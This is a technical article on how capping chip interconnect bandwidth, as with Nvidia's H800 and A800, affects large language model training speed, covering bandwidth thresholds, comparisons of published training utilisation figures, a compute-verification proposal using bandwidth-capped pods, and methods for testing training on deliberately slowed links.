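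With eight chips and full overlap, the penalty begins when the layer's width falls below about 6,900. Between that width and about 3,100, the H800 has to wait for its link while the H100 does not, and the slowdown grows as the layer gets narrower. Below about 3,100 both chips wait, so the H800 takes 2.25 times as long, the full ratio of the link speeds. In the textbook's own example, a matrix multiplication split over two of Google's chips, whether the link causes a delay also depends on the width of the matrix, not on the number of tokens.

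Overlapping transfers with computation more fully can increase the percentage slowdown. At a width of 4,096, the slowdown is 54% with no overlap and 69% with full overlap. Overlap speeds up both chips, but it hides all of the H100's transfer time and only part of the H800's. So although the sum and the maximum of compute and transfer time are limits on each chip's step time, the slowdowns calculated from them are not necessarily limits on the actual slowdown.

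Because of this threshold, the percentage cut in bandwidth is a poor predictor of the percentage of speed lost. In the original example with full overlap, Nvidia could have cut the H100's link from 450 GB/s to 169 GB/s, a reduction of 62%, without adding any time. Halving the remaining bandwidth would double the time. Effects vary similarly for network links in practice. *TRANSIT* reports that the same cut from 400 to 100 gigabits per second reduced throughput by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on the set-up.

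The same cut also does more harm on a faster chip. Reducing the A100's link speed by a third, as Nvidia did to make the A800, slows the example layer by 7.5% with no overlap. The same proportional cut to the H100 would slow it by 14%, because the H100 finishes the arithmetic sooner and transfers take up a larger share of the time. According to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 7.2-fold from the A100 to the B200, Nvidia's 2024 chip, while the speed of the scale-up link tripled and that of connections between servers doubled. A layer therefore needs 2.4 times as many operations per byte to hide its transfers over the B200's full-speed scale-up link as on the A100.

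Data parallelism has a different threshold, which does depend on the number of tokens. Each chip sends about four bytes for every parameter it holds. This transfer can overlap with the backward pass, which takes four operations per parameter for each token. The number of operations per byte therefore equals the number of tokens each copy of the model processes per step. On an H100 with a 50 GB/s network adapter, the threshold is about 12,000 tokens per copy.

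*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s with 16 million tokens per step. Each of the 128 copies of the model processed about 125,000 tokens per step, ten times the threshold. If Meta had dropped pipeline parallelism and used 16 times as many copies, each would have processed only about 8,000 tokens, and the network would have slowed training.

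Overlap is rarely perfect, but data-parallel traffic can still add very little time. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s, where the gradient all-reduce takes 689 ms. If 85% of it overlaps with arithmetic, the remaining 103 ms adds to 8.3 seconds of computing. Halving the network speed at the same 85% overlap would add 103 ms more and slow the run by about 1%.

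For expert parallelism, the threshold depends mainly on the size of each expert. If an expert consists of three matrices that connect the model's width to an inner width of 2,048, its forward pass performs about 3,100 operations per byte sent, regardless of the number of tokens or chosen experts. That is just above the 2,970 needed to hide the transfers over an H800's scale-up link, but only a quarter of the roughly 12,000 needed over the network. For a model with small experts spread across many servers, the network can therefore be a tighter limit than the capped scale-up link, even though Nvidia did not reduce the H800's network speed. Sending each token only once to each server and overlapping the transfers with attention both ease this limit.

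### What the estimate leaves out

Links rarely reach their nominal bandwidth. 邱 (2026), in *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, measured 366 GB/s for large all-reduces among four H100s, and Zhao and colleagues put the achievable speed of the H800's link at about 160 GB/s. Each is about 80% of the nominal one-way figure, so the ratio between the chips hardly changes. But with these speeds, the slowdown in the worked example rises from 34% to 41% with no overlap and from zero to 6% with full overlap. The full-overlap slowdown appears because transfers take longer than the arithmetic when the link runs below 169 GB/s. Li and colleagues measured a one-way speed of up to 174 GB/s on their 400 GB/s links, which would bring that slowdown back to zero. Near this threshold, an error of a few percent in the bandwidth can determine whether the full-overlap estimate shows any slowdown.

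The formulas also ignore latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. A ring all-reduce over eight chips takes 14 rounds, each with its own delay, and these delays take up most of the transfer time for small messages. Li and colleagues found that the 400 GB/s links needed messages of 128 MB to reach full speed. The payload in the example is just above that, but with 1,024 tokens it would be only 17 MB, so the number of tokens matters in practice even though it cancels out of the formula. Latency generally makes the percentage slowdown smaller, because a bandwidth cap does not lengthen the delay, which therefore adds roughly the same time on both chips. Operations that depend on memory bandwidth also make the percentage slowdown smaller when the chips differ only in link bandwidth.

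Congestion occurs when several transfers compete for the same link. Li and colleagues saw no congestion in the core of the network when a single job ran on servers with one network adapter per chip. On their older servers, chips that shared an adapter did compete for it. They also note that two jobs sharing a link will typically get half the bandwidth each. A formula for a single layer cannot account for this sharing, but a simulation of the whole cluster can.

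Sending data uses some of the chip's computing units, so transfers slow the arithmetic even when they fully overlap with it. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek used up to 20 of the H800's 132 units for communication during training. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, overlapped pipeline and data traffic occupied about 10% of the units and slowed the arithmetic by about 8%. When they moved the sending to separate copying hardware on the chip, training throughput rose by up to 5%. A slower link may keep the units busy for longer. If transfers in the worked example slowed arithmetic by 8% while they lasted, the penalty with full overlap would be about 3% instead of zero.

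### A cap low enough to block training

The calculation can also start from a target slowdown and find the bandwidth cap that would cause it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) did this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for a possible international agreement against large training runs. They propose dividing a data centre into pods, groups of chips with fast links inside but very little bandwidth to other pods. Inspectors and cameras would check the cabling. The pods could still run finished models, which mainly requires moving text in and out, but training one large model across many pods would be extremely slow.

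Their example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s:

- In ordinary data parallelism, a pod sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients per step. Each step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction.
- Training methods that communicate rarely might exchange data 100 times less often, and compression might make each exchange 100 times smaller. The pod then sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.
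- A cap of 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), or one megabit per second, stretches each exchange from 620 seconds to 18 hours. Training takes about 100 times as long.

The limit also has to be high enough for running models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod reading text at full speed needs about 85 KB/s, so the limit has to lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s. They chose a value near the bottom of that range to make training as slow as possible.

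The H800's cap is far looser than one that would prevent training. The 128 network adapters in a pod can carry 6,400 GB/s in total, about 49 times what ordinary data parallelism needs in this example. The proposed cap is about 50 million times lower than that total, whereas Nvidia cut the H800's scale-up link by a factor of 2.25.

Scher and Thiergart also checked whether a lab could get around the cap with pipeline parallelism, which sends much less data than exchanging full gradients. They considered a very deep model with a width of 5,000, split over 128 pods. At 125 KB/s, only 12.5 tokens per second could pass from one pod to the next. Even if compression and similar methods raised this a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's did.

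However, the 100-fold slowdown depends on the size of the cluster. If the model fits in one pod, a lab can train on that pod alone, so the cap can't slow training by a factor much larger than the number of pods. A cluster of 16,384 chips has 128 pods, so a 100-fold slowdown is possible. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would make only 16 pods, and training on one of them would take about 16 times as long as on an uncapped cluster. Smaller pods would raise this limit, but a stricter cap between pods would not.

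Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration and call the adjustment for distributed training a large source of error. The evidence that pods can exchange data 100 times less often comes mostly from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning, a short additional stage of training. Multiplying the two gains assumes that neither reduces the other. The 85 KB/s figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from a test on 16 GPUs to pods of 128.

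The proposal has practical problems as well. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model through the capped connection would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that allows full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. If future training consists mostly of models generating text to learn from, each pod could do most of that work on its own, so the cap might slow training very little.

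## Reading training reports from capped and uncapped chips

Several developers have published training speeds for runs on the capped A800 and H800. Comparing these with the speeds of runs on the uncapped A100 and H100 is an easy way to look for a slowdown in real training. But no developer seems to have published the same full run on both kinds of chip, so every comparison also reflects differences in the model, the cluster and the software. These differences often affect speed more than the cap plausibly could.

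### Putting the reports on a common basis

The most useful figure in a training report is the number of tokens each chip processes per second. Readers can use it to recalculate MFU against the 16-bit peak, leaving out attention FLOPs, whatever convention the developers used.

*Skywork* (2023) contains all the figures needed for this recount. Its developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 A800s at 1,873 tokens per second per chip, and report an MFU of 56.5%. The model's dimensions imply 13.85 billion parameters, so each token takes 83 billion operations. Each chip therefore delivered 156 trillion operations per second, or 50% of its peak. Counting the full attention matrix adds 12 billion operations per token and raises the MFU to 57%, close to the reported figure, so the developers evidently counted it too. Many others do the same, using a formula from Google's PaLM model. *Efficient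 Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets out this formula for A100s and H100s.

Some reports give only the number of operations per second. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 180 trillion on each of its 1,024 A800s, or 58% of the peak. It is unclear which operations this figure includes. If it includes the full attention matrix, the MFU without attention is about 51%. If it also includes a repeated forward pass, the MFU is about 38%.

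Dates and token counts can settle this kind of doubt. *FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 192 A800s and enlarged twice during training, from 16 to 51 to 101 billion parameters. It reports utilization of 51% to 53% for the three stages. In the last stage, the model trained on 26.54 billion tokens in 6.54 days, which works out to 245 tokens per second per chip and an MFU of 49% with full attention, compared with the published 53%. The gap probably reflects stoppages. The 53% cannot include a repeated forward pass, because the true MFU would then have been below 40%.

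Older A100 reports need the same care. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of peak speed, but their formula counts the repeated forward pass. Without it, the figure is about 39%. *MiCS* (2022) reports 170 trillion operations per second per chip, or 54% of peak, for a 100-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s. It compares its speed directly with Megatron-LM's, so it may count operations the same way.

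*MegaScale* (2024), from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reports 55.2% on 12,288 chips. It describes ByteDance's largest cluster as using "Ampere" GPUs, a name that covers both the A100 and the A800, so its result can't serve as an uncapped baseline.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports H100 tests from Nvidia's own cluster, including one of Meta's Llama 3 405B at 54% of the chip's peak. Patel and Nishball put the cost at $1.95 per million tokens and assume that a chip costs $1.42 an hour, which implies 202 tokens per second per chip. That rate is 50% of peak if attention is not counted and 54% if the full attention matrix is counted. They also cite the 41% that Meta reported for its actual training run.

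The table lists these runs alongside DeepSeek-V3 and two of Nvidia's tests of mixture-of-experts models. All percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak, link speeds are totals for both directions, and B stands for billion parameters. The last column gives a range where it is unclear what the developers counted.

| Run | Chip | Link (GB/s) | Chips | Model | Number format | MFU as published or implied | Attention counted | MFU without attention |
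|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A800 | 400 | 1,024 | Dense, 7B and 13B | 16-bit | 58% | Unclear | 38–58% |
| *Skywork* | A800 | 400 | 512 | Dense, 13B | 16-bit | 56.5% | Full | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, FLM-101B | A800 | 400 | 192 | Dense, 101B | 16-bit | 53% | Unclear | 51–53% |
| *MiCS* | A100 | 600 | 512 | Dense, 100B | 16-bit | 54% | Unclear | 40–54% |
| Narayanan and colleagues | A100 | 600 | 3,072 | Dense, 1,000B | 16-bit | 52% | Full | 39% |
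| *MegaScale* | A100 or A800 | 600 or 400 | 12,288 | Dense, 175B | 16-bit | 55% | Unclear | 54% |
| Zhao and colleagues | H800 | 400 | 2,048 | DeepSeek-V3 (experts) | Mostly 8-bit | 39% | Half | 35% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | H100 | 900 | 1,024 | DeepSeek-V3 (experts) | Mostly 8-bit | 37% | Probably half | 32% |
| Same | H100 | 900 | 256 | Qwen3-235B (experts) | 16-bit | 32% | Probably half | 28% |
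| Patel and Nishball, Nvidia's test | H100 | 900 | 2,304 | Dense, 405B | 16-bit | 54% | Full | 50% |
| Patel and Nishball, Meta's run | H100 | 900 | About 16,000 | Dense, 405B | 16-bit | 41% | Unclear | 38–41% |

### The A800 against the A100

The A800 runs show no visible penalty. The clearest A100 baseline is the test in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, where a dense 175-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 51.4%. FLM-101B reached 53% on A800s with the same family of software. Taken literally, these figures mean the capped chips trained 3% faster.

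The result depends heavily on the baseline. FLM-101B trained at 165 trillion operations per second, which implies a slowdown of 3% from the 170 trillion in *MiCS*. Li and colleagues compare their speed with that of GLM-130B, a Chinese model trained at 135 trillion on A100s. On that comparison, FLM-101B's A800 run took 18% less time for the same arithmetic.

A penalty of the expected size would be too small to see in this spread. FLM-101B's last training stage split layers with a width of 10,240 over four chips. For that set-up, the specification-sheet formulas predict that the cap slows the forward and backward passes by about 2%, even if no transfer overlaps with arithmetic. The Skywork developers avoided tensor parallelism, so their chips sent little data over the capped link, and their high MFU is almost no evidence of how much the cap would slow a run that relied on that link. Baichuan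 2's developers used tensor parallelism inside each server, so their 58% would be more informative if it were clear what that figure included.

These runs date from 2021 to 2023 and cover two old chips. They are also a poor guide to the H800. Relative to arithmetic speed, an A800 has about 40% more link bandwidth than an uncapped H100, while an H800 has less than half as much as the H100. A run that is barely slowed by the A800's cap could still lose time on an H800.

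### Differences that have nothing to do with the cap

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does not compare its speeds with Nvidia's, because the chips, links, models, batches and software all differ. Capped and uncapped runs usually differ in these ways too, and the published figures give some idea of how much each difference affects the comparison.

**Type of model.** Mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently than dense ones, with or without a cap. In Nvidia's 16-bit tests on H100s, Llama 3 405B reached 54% utilization, and Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, reached 32%. One reason is that small experts require small matrix multiplications. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplications take up about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3.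 Choosing experts and reordering tokens adds about 9% to each layer's running time. Someone who compared DeepSeek-V3 on H800s with Nvidia's test of Llama 3 on H100s would find a slowdown of 43% without attention, and could easily attribute the experts' effect to the link.

**Cluster size.** ByteDance's engineers tested Megatron-LM on the same model with 256 and then 1,024 chips. With the batch kept at 768 sequences, MFU fell from 53% to 45%, a slowdown of 19%. The loss is much smaller when the batch grows with the cluster. Patel and Nishball found that MFU for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 54.5% on 64 H100s to 53.7% on about 2,000. In 8-bit arithmetic the drop was larger, from 38.1% to 35.5% of the 8-bit peak.

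Training on long sequences usually lowers MFU, because developers have to split each sequence across chips or recompute more to save memory. MFU in Meta's Llama 3 run dropped from 41% to 38% when sequences went from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a drop from 21% to 14% in the long-context phase of a run on A100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for ordinary pretraining on Nvidia's B300 and 13.7% at 32,000 tokens, though part of that drop may be because its MFU calculation leaves out attention, which takes up more of the arithmetic in long sequences.

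Longer sequences can also raise the rate of useful arithmetic. On Nvidia's GB300, Qwen3-235B ran at 974 trillion operations per second with sequences of 4,096 tokens and at 1,150 trillion with 131,072, even though the chips processed 76% fewer tokens per second, because attention required much more arithmetic per token. When two runs use different sequence lengths, the one with the higher MFU can therefore process fewer tokens per second.

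**Number format.** An 8-bit run looks more efficient when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak than against its 8-bit peak. When Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit raised the speed from 3,298 to 4,020 tokens per second per chip, a gain of 22%. The gain can be larger for dense models. In tests published by Patel and Nishball, Llama 3 405B trained 59% faster on the H100 in 8-bit than in 16-bit. The 8-bit run reached 43% of the chip's 8-bit peak, which is equal to 86% of its 16-bit peak.

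8-bit arithmetic raises DeepSeek's H800 figures relative to those of a 16-bit run. If the gain was also 22% for DeepSeek, its MFU without attention would have been 28% in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as for Qwen3-235B on H100s. The match is only suggestive, since the models differ and the gain on an H800 may not have been 22%.

**Age of the software.** Patel and Nishball tracked one test, training a model with the shape of GPT-3 on 128 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, improvements in Nvidia's software between January and December 2024 raised MFU from 34% to 54% and speed by 57%. The 8-bit version sped up by 34%. Newer software could therefore give an H800 run from late 2024 an advantage over an H100 run from early that year that is far larger than the cap's likely effect.

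Software quality can also differ widely between developers at the same date. On the same 12,288 chips, *MegaScale* reached 55.2% and the version of Megatron-LM that ByteDance started from reached 41.2%. Part of that gap came from changes to the model. In a test on 256 chips, ByteDance's improvements added 17.6 percentage points in total. Simpler layers and attention that needs less computation contributed 5.6 of those points, and a larger batch contributed another 3. The rest came mostly from better overlap of transfers with arithmetic and from faster code.

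Even runs of the same model on the same type of chip can differ widely in efficiency. Meta's 41% for Llama 3 405B and Nvidia's 54% imply a 32% difference in training time, though neither company's chips were capped. Meta used about seven times as many chips and presumably older software. The choice of data centre also matters. Patel and Nishball note that one of Google Cloud's H100 services had an MFU 10% below average for a dense model of about 70 billion parameters, and 15% to 20% below average for a mixture-of-experts model.

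Developers are more likely to publish a utilization figure if it is good, and they can choose which figure to give. ByteDance's engineers found that identical jobs ran at different speeds because about 0.5% of the machines were slow and held up the rest. A developer who published only the fastest of several such jobs would overstate the normal speed. Nvidia says its mixture-of-experts results come from the best settings it found, whereas a developer in the middle of a long run may be using slower ones.

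Poor results do get published, however. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s, and EngGPT2's 21% on A100s is less than half of what the A800 runs achieved. Neither result is evidence about the effect of links. The comparison between capped and uncapped chips would be biased if companies that struggled with A800s or H800s withheld their results more often than companies that struggled with uncapped chips. That seems plausible, since the companies that published high figures were also advertising their engineering, but there is no good way to measure it.

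### Chips that differ in every respect

Comparisons with Chinese accelerators have all these problems, and the chips themselves also differ. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training mixture-of-experts models of up to about a trillion parameters on 12,288 accelerators from an unnamed vendor, with an MFU of 35%. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 480 trillion operations per second, 64 GB of memory and 400 GB/s links within the server. Each server of eight chips has four network adapters, half as many as a standard H100 server.

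The 400 GB/s figure matches the H800's cap, but the chip has only about half the H800's arithmetic speed. If the figure is a two-way total, the chip has 0.83 GB/s of link bandwidth per trillion operations per second, close to the H100's 0.91 and about twice the H800's 0.40. Its smaller memory also causes losses unrelated to link bandwidth. In a test on 512 chips, MFU was 24.6% with a cautious memory policy that repeated each layer's forward pass, compared with 30% with a more aggressive policy under which training sometimes ran out of memory and crashed. The developers also chose their models' shapes to suit the hardware.

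Huawei's Ascend chips raise the same difficulty. They differ from Nvidia's chips in arithmetic speed, memory, links and software, and there is no otherwise identical Ascend chip with faster links to compare them with. A high MFU on Ascend chips shows that Huawei's engineers use them well, and a low one could have many causes, so we can't use either to isolate the effect of a bandwidth cap.

### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and H100s

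The most closely matched runs on capped and uncapped chips both used DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 capped H800s at 1,542 tokens per second per chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that Nvidia later ran it on 1,024 uncapped H100s at 1,412 tokens per second per chip. Both runs used sequences of 4,096 tokens and did most of the arithmetic in a similar 8-bit format. Nvidia's engineers also used DeepEP, the software that DeepSeek wrote and released for exchanging tokens between experts.

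Since the model is the same, the speeds give the slowdown directly:

slowdown = 1,412 / 1,542 − 1 = −8%

A slower link can't speed up training, so the true penalty is at least zero. The other differences between the two runs must therefore have favoured the H800 by at least 8%.

The most likely difference is tuning. DeepSeek's engineers built their software around one model and one cluster, and they had a multi-month run to justify the effort. Nvidia's engineers were testing a general-purpose program on several models and chips, and they expect its speed to improve. The penalty therefore depends on how much faster the H100s could run with software as well suited to them as DeepSeek's was to the H800s:

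| Possible speed-up of the H100 run | H100 tokens per second per chip | Implied penalty for the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,412 | −8% |
| 9% | 1,542 | 0% |
| 20% | 1,696 | 10% |
| 34% | 1,892 | 23% |
| 42% | 2,005 | 30% |

The 34% is the speed-up from a year of software work on 8-bit training of GPT-3 on H100s. It is a generous allowance because the H100 was already a mature chip when Nvidia ran its DeepSeek-V3 test, though 8-bit training of models with many small experts was newer. With that allowance, the pair is consistent with any penalty from zero to about 23%. For the penalty to reach the top of the 10% to 30% range that Reuters reported, Nvidia's software would have to have had room for a 42% speed-up.

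Two other differences suggest a figure in the lower part of the range. Nvidia made the model spread tokens evenly over its experts, which isn't possible in a real run. Zhai and colleagues found loads of more than 1.2 times the average in 2.9% of training steps, and in those steps the MFU of two existing systems fell by about a fifth. That reduces MFU by less than 1% on average, but smaller imbalances in the other steps may lower it further. Nvidia's cluster was also half the size of DeepSeek's, and a larger one would probably have been slightly slower per chip.

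DeepSeek's own timings give a rough second estimate. Zhao and colleagues report that a step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when pipeline stages sat idle. With full-speed links, DeepSeek's engineers could have replaced some pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism. If that had removed all the idle time without adding other delays, the step would have taken 17.9 seconds, for a penalty of about 12%. In practice, the change would have removed only part of the idle time, and tensor parallelism would have added its own transfers. But the timings don't show how much of the other 17.9 seconds was spent waiting for communication, so 12% isn't a firm upper limit.

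Both estimates take DeepSeek's design as given, so they leave out anything a model designed for H100s might have gained.

Measurements within a single cluster can be far more precise. Zhao and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V3 on the same 2,048 H800s with the same software but two different network layouts. The speeds, 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day, differed by 0.1%, so a test that changed only the link speed could detect a penalty as small as 1% or 2%.

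## Testing with a slowed link

The cleanest way to measure how much a bandwidth cap slows training is to train the same model on the same cluster at full link speed and again with the link slowed, keeping the batch size and software fixed. Any change in step time then comes from the link. Comparing the H100 and H200 gives a similar test of memory bandwidth, because the two chips differ only in their memory, but someone testing link bandwidth has to slow the link themselves.

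### How to run the test

The first step is to measure how fast data moves, because many clusters fall far short of their rated speed. In *Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training*, Hanindhito, Patel and John (2024) tested the network between two servers with four A100s each. Data sent directly from one chip's memory to another's reached 52% of the rated bandwidth, or 42% when it passed through the server's other processor. In *High-Speed Data Communication With Advanced Networks in Large Language Model Training*, Dai, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested two communication protocols on the same link, rated at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). One reached up to 60 Gbps and the other only 20.

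A tester who skips this step may set a cap above the speed the link actually reaches, which would have no effect. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that on DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster, direct transfers between a chip and its 200 Gbps network card reached at most about 77 Gbps. Capping the card at 100 Gbps would not have slowed those transfers, and the tester might have wrongly concluded that training didn't need the bandwidth.

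The achieved speed also depends on the kind of exchange and the number of chips, so the measurement should match the training run in both. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) found that all-reduces stayed fast as the number of servers grew, but all-gathers, the exchanges that collect slices of a model from many chips, slowed down. On the older servers that Li and colleagues tested, speed even depended on which pair of chips was communicating.

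The next step is to slow the link, most easily by limiting the network cards with standard software. Every card needs the same limit, because the chips wait for one another. *TRANSIT* reports that slowing the cards in just one of 16 servers from 400 to 100 Gbps halved the throughput of the whole 64-chip job. A single faulty card in the full-speed run could therefore slow it enough to hide most of the limit's effect.

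The scale-up link is harder to slow. In *Disable individual links of NVLink 2.0*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked how to reduce the link's bandwidth step by step for this kind of test and was told it wasn't possible. Engineers can instead make the software bypass the direct link and send data over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a chip and its host computer. On an H100, this cuts the available bandwidth from 450 GB/s to about 64 GB/s in each direction. Because this is a sevenfold reduction, compared with 2.25-fold for the H800, the test can only give a loose upper bound on the H800's penalty.

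Newer software may offer a less drastic way to slow the link. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* lists functions that set the link's bandwidth mode on one chip or a whole system. AMD's *PCIe Control* documents a function that limits the PCIe speeds a chip may use.

After slowing the link, the tester runs some warm-up steps before timing. Fernandez and colleagues ran 60 steps and discarded the first 10, while Hanindhito and colleagues ran 10 and collected data from the fifth. Besides step time, the tester should record exposed communication, which is the time a chip spends sending data but not computing. Fernandez and colleagues calculated it using a profiler, a program that logs when each operation starts and ends. If the step gets two seconds longer but exposed communication grows by only half a second, the slower link is also delaying the arithmetic, or something else has changed.

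These measurements give the slowdown before engineers adapt the training setup to the slower link. To see how much of that slowdown they could avoid, the tester has to search for the best way to split the work at each link speed, including full speed, and time the training steps again.

The last step is to repeat these steps at several link speeds and draw a curve. *SPICE* (2026) does so for eight Nvidia A6000s with caps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 Gbps. Throughput dropped as the cap tightened with ordinary training methods, but hardly changed with a method that sends only a small part of the model's parameters. The models had only 134 million and 551 million parameters, so the numbers don't carry over to large runs.

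### A fourfold cut on H100s

One of the clearest tests on modern chips is in *TRANSIT*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM. They trained Llama 3 70B on H100s, each with a 400 Gbps network card, then capped the cards at 100 Gbps. They defined bandwidth sensitivity as throughput at 400 Gbps divided by throughput at 100 Gbps.

The test covered two ways of splitting the model: fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters, and a hybrid that adds tensor parallelism within each server. The researchers then ran both on fewer chips, using the host computers' memory for data that no longer fit in the chips' memory.

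| Split | Chips | Some data in host memory | Sensitivity | Slowdown at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded | 24 | No | 1.5 | 50% |
| Fully sharded | 8 | Yes | 1.3 | 30% |
| Sharded with tensor parallelism | 16 | No | 2.4 | 140% |
| Sharded with tensor parallelism | 8 | Yes | 1.5 | 50% |

With the same model and the same kind of chip, the slowdown is nearly three times as large for the hybrid split as for the fully sharded one. The batch settings may explain the difference. In the fully sharded run, each of a server's four chips processed its own sequence, so the server did four sequences' worth of arithmetic each time it fetched the model. In the hybrid run, the four chips shared one sequence. The server still fetched roughly the same amount of data over its network cards, but it had only a quarter as much arithmetic to overlap with the transfer.

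Moving to fewer chips lowered the sensitivity for two reasons. In the hybrid run, using two servers instead of four cut each server's network traffic by a third. Reading data from host memory also added time that doesn't depend on the network. Sensitivity can therefore be low partly because a run is slow for other reasons. At 400 Gbps, the eight-chip hybrid run was about 10% slower per chip than the 16-chip run, but at 100 Gbps it was 44% faster.

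Measurements at two speeds are not enough to predict the effect of a milder cap. The fully sharded run, for example, had a sensitivity of 1.5. If none of its transfers overlapped with arithmetic, they took up 17% of each step at 400 Gbps, and halving the network speed would slow training by 17%. If they overlapped perfectly, they lasted 38% as long as the arithmetic at 400 Gbps and would last 75% as long at 200 Gbps, so halving the speed would not slow training. For the hybrid run, the same calculation gives a slowdown of between 20% and 47%. A third measurement at 200 Gbps would have shown which assumption was closer to the truth.

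### Why the split matters more than the chip

Dai and colleagues found an even larger contrast between two ways of splitting training across up to eight A100s. Moving from 10 Gbps Ethernet to a 100 Gbps network made training 4.8 times as fast with data parallelism but only 1.2 times as fast with pipeline parallelism, which sends much less data.

Both the protocol and the bandwidth contributed to that difference. The models also had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained with small batches, so a large run with well-chosen batches would be far less sensitive to bandwidth under data parallelism.

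Splitting the work poorly between chips can also slow training more than a slow link does. When Hanindhito and colleagues trained across two servers with Megatron-LM, which splits layers between chips, throughput was 25% to 30% of what they got with a sharded form of data parallelism. Within a single server, where the traffic stayed on NVLink, the two were about equally fast.

### Two clusters with different networks

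*Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (Wang, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) compared two clusters instead of throttling one. Both had servers with four 40 GB A100s, but one network provided 200 Gbps per chip and the other 100 Gbps. The researchers trained models with 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, using the same versions of the main software on both clusters. They could use up to 512 chips on the faster cluster but only 128 on the slower one.

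The paper's conclusion is that doubling the bandwidth could make training 9% more efficient for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But the network doesn't account for all of the gap between the clusters. In tests with sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model ran 9% faster on the cluster with the faster network even when it used a single server, so that no data crossed the network. For the smallest model, the single-server gap was 19%, and the runs reserved different amounts of memory, which suggests that their settings differed.

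The tests with sequences of 512 tokens are more reliable because the single-server speeds match almost exactly. At 128 chips, MFU was one or two percentage points lower on the slower network for every model from 1.3 to 65 billion parameters. The table converts the published throughputs into slowdowns.

| Chips | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
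| 4 (one server) | 0.1% | | |
| 8 | −0.2% | 12% | |
| 16 | 0.5% | 1.0% | |
| 32 | 6.5% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| 64 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 128 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Halving the network speed usually slowed training by between 0% and 7%. The results vary too much for a more precise estimate. There is no obvious reason why bandwidth should matter more at 32 chips than at 64, so those runs may have included a slow server or been affected by other network traffic.

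The 12% difference for the 13-billion-parameter model looks less like noise. On eight chips, memory limited each chip to 3,584 tokens at a time. The 65-billion-parameter model on 64 chips was limited even further, to 3,072 tokens per chip, and trained 45% slower on the slower network. When the researchers used longer sequences and 6,144 tokens per chip, that model trained equally fast on both clusters.

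This is the threshold from the specification-sheet estimate. If each server receives the model's weights once and shares them among its chips, a 100 Gbps network delivers them in the time an A100 needs for the forward pass on about 3,700 tokens. A chip with fewer tokens has to wait for the weights. At 200 Gbps, the threshold is half as high. The threshold is higher if the network runs below its rated speed, which may be why the measured losses were larger than this calculation predicts.

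### How sensitivity grows with the cluster

A test on 16 or 128 chips is likely to understate how sensitive a larger run is to link bandwidth, if the larger run splits its work in the same way. Fernandez and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s, using sharded data parallelism and giving every chip two sequences of 4,096 tokens. Throughput per chip fell by 37% between 128 and 2,048 chips, so each chip took 59% longer to process the same number of tokens. Above 128 chips, the transfers took longer than the arithmetic they overlapped with, so the chips had to wait for data.

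MFU falls more steeply if the total batch stays fixed instead of growing with the cluster. With 32 sequences per step, it fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32 servers, even though the researchers chose the best split for each cluster size.

Faster chips have a similar effect to larger clusters. With the best split for each chip, MFU was 59.7% on A100s but only 40.8% on H100s, whose links are slower relative to their arithmetic.

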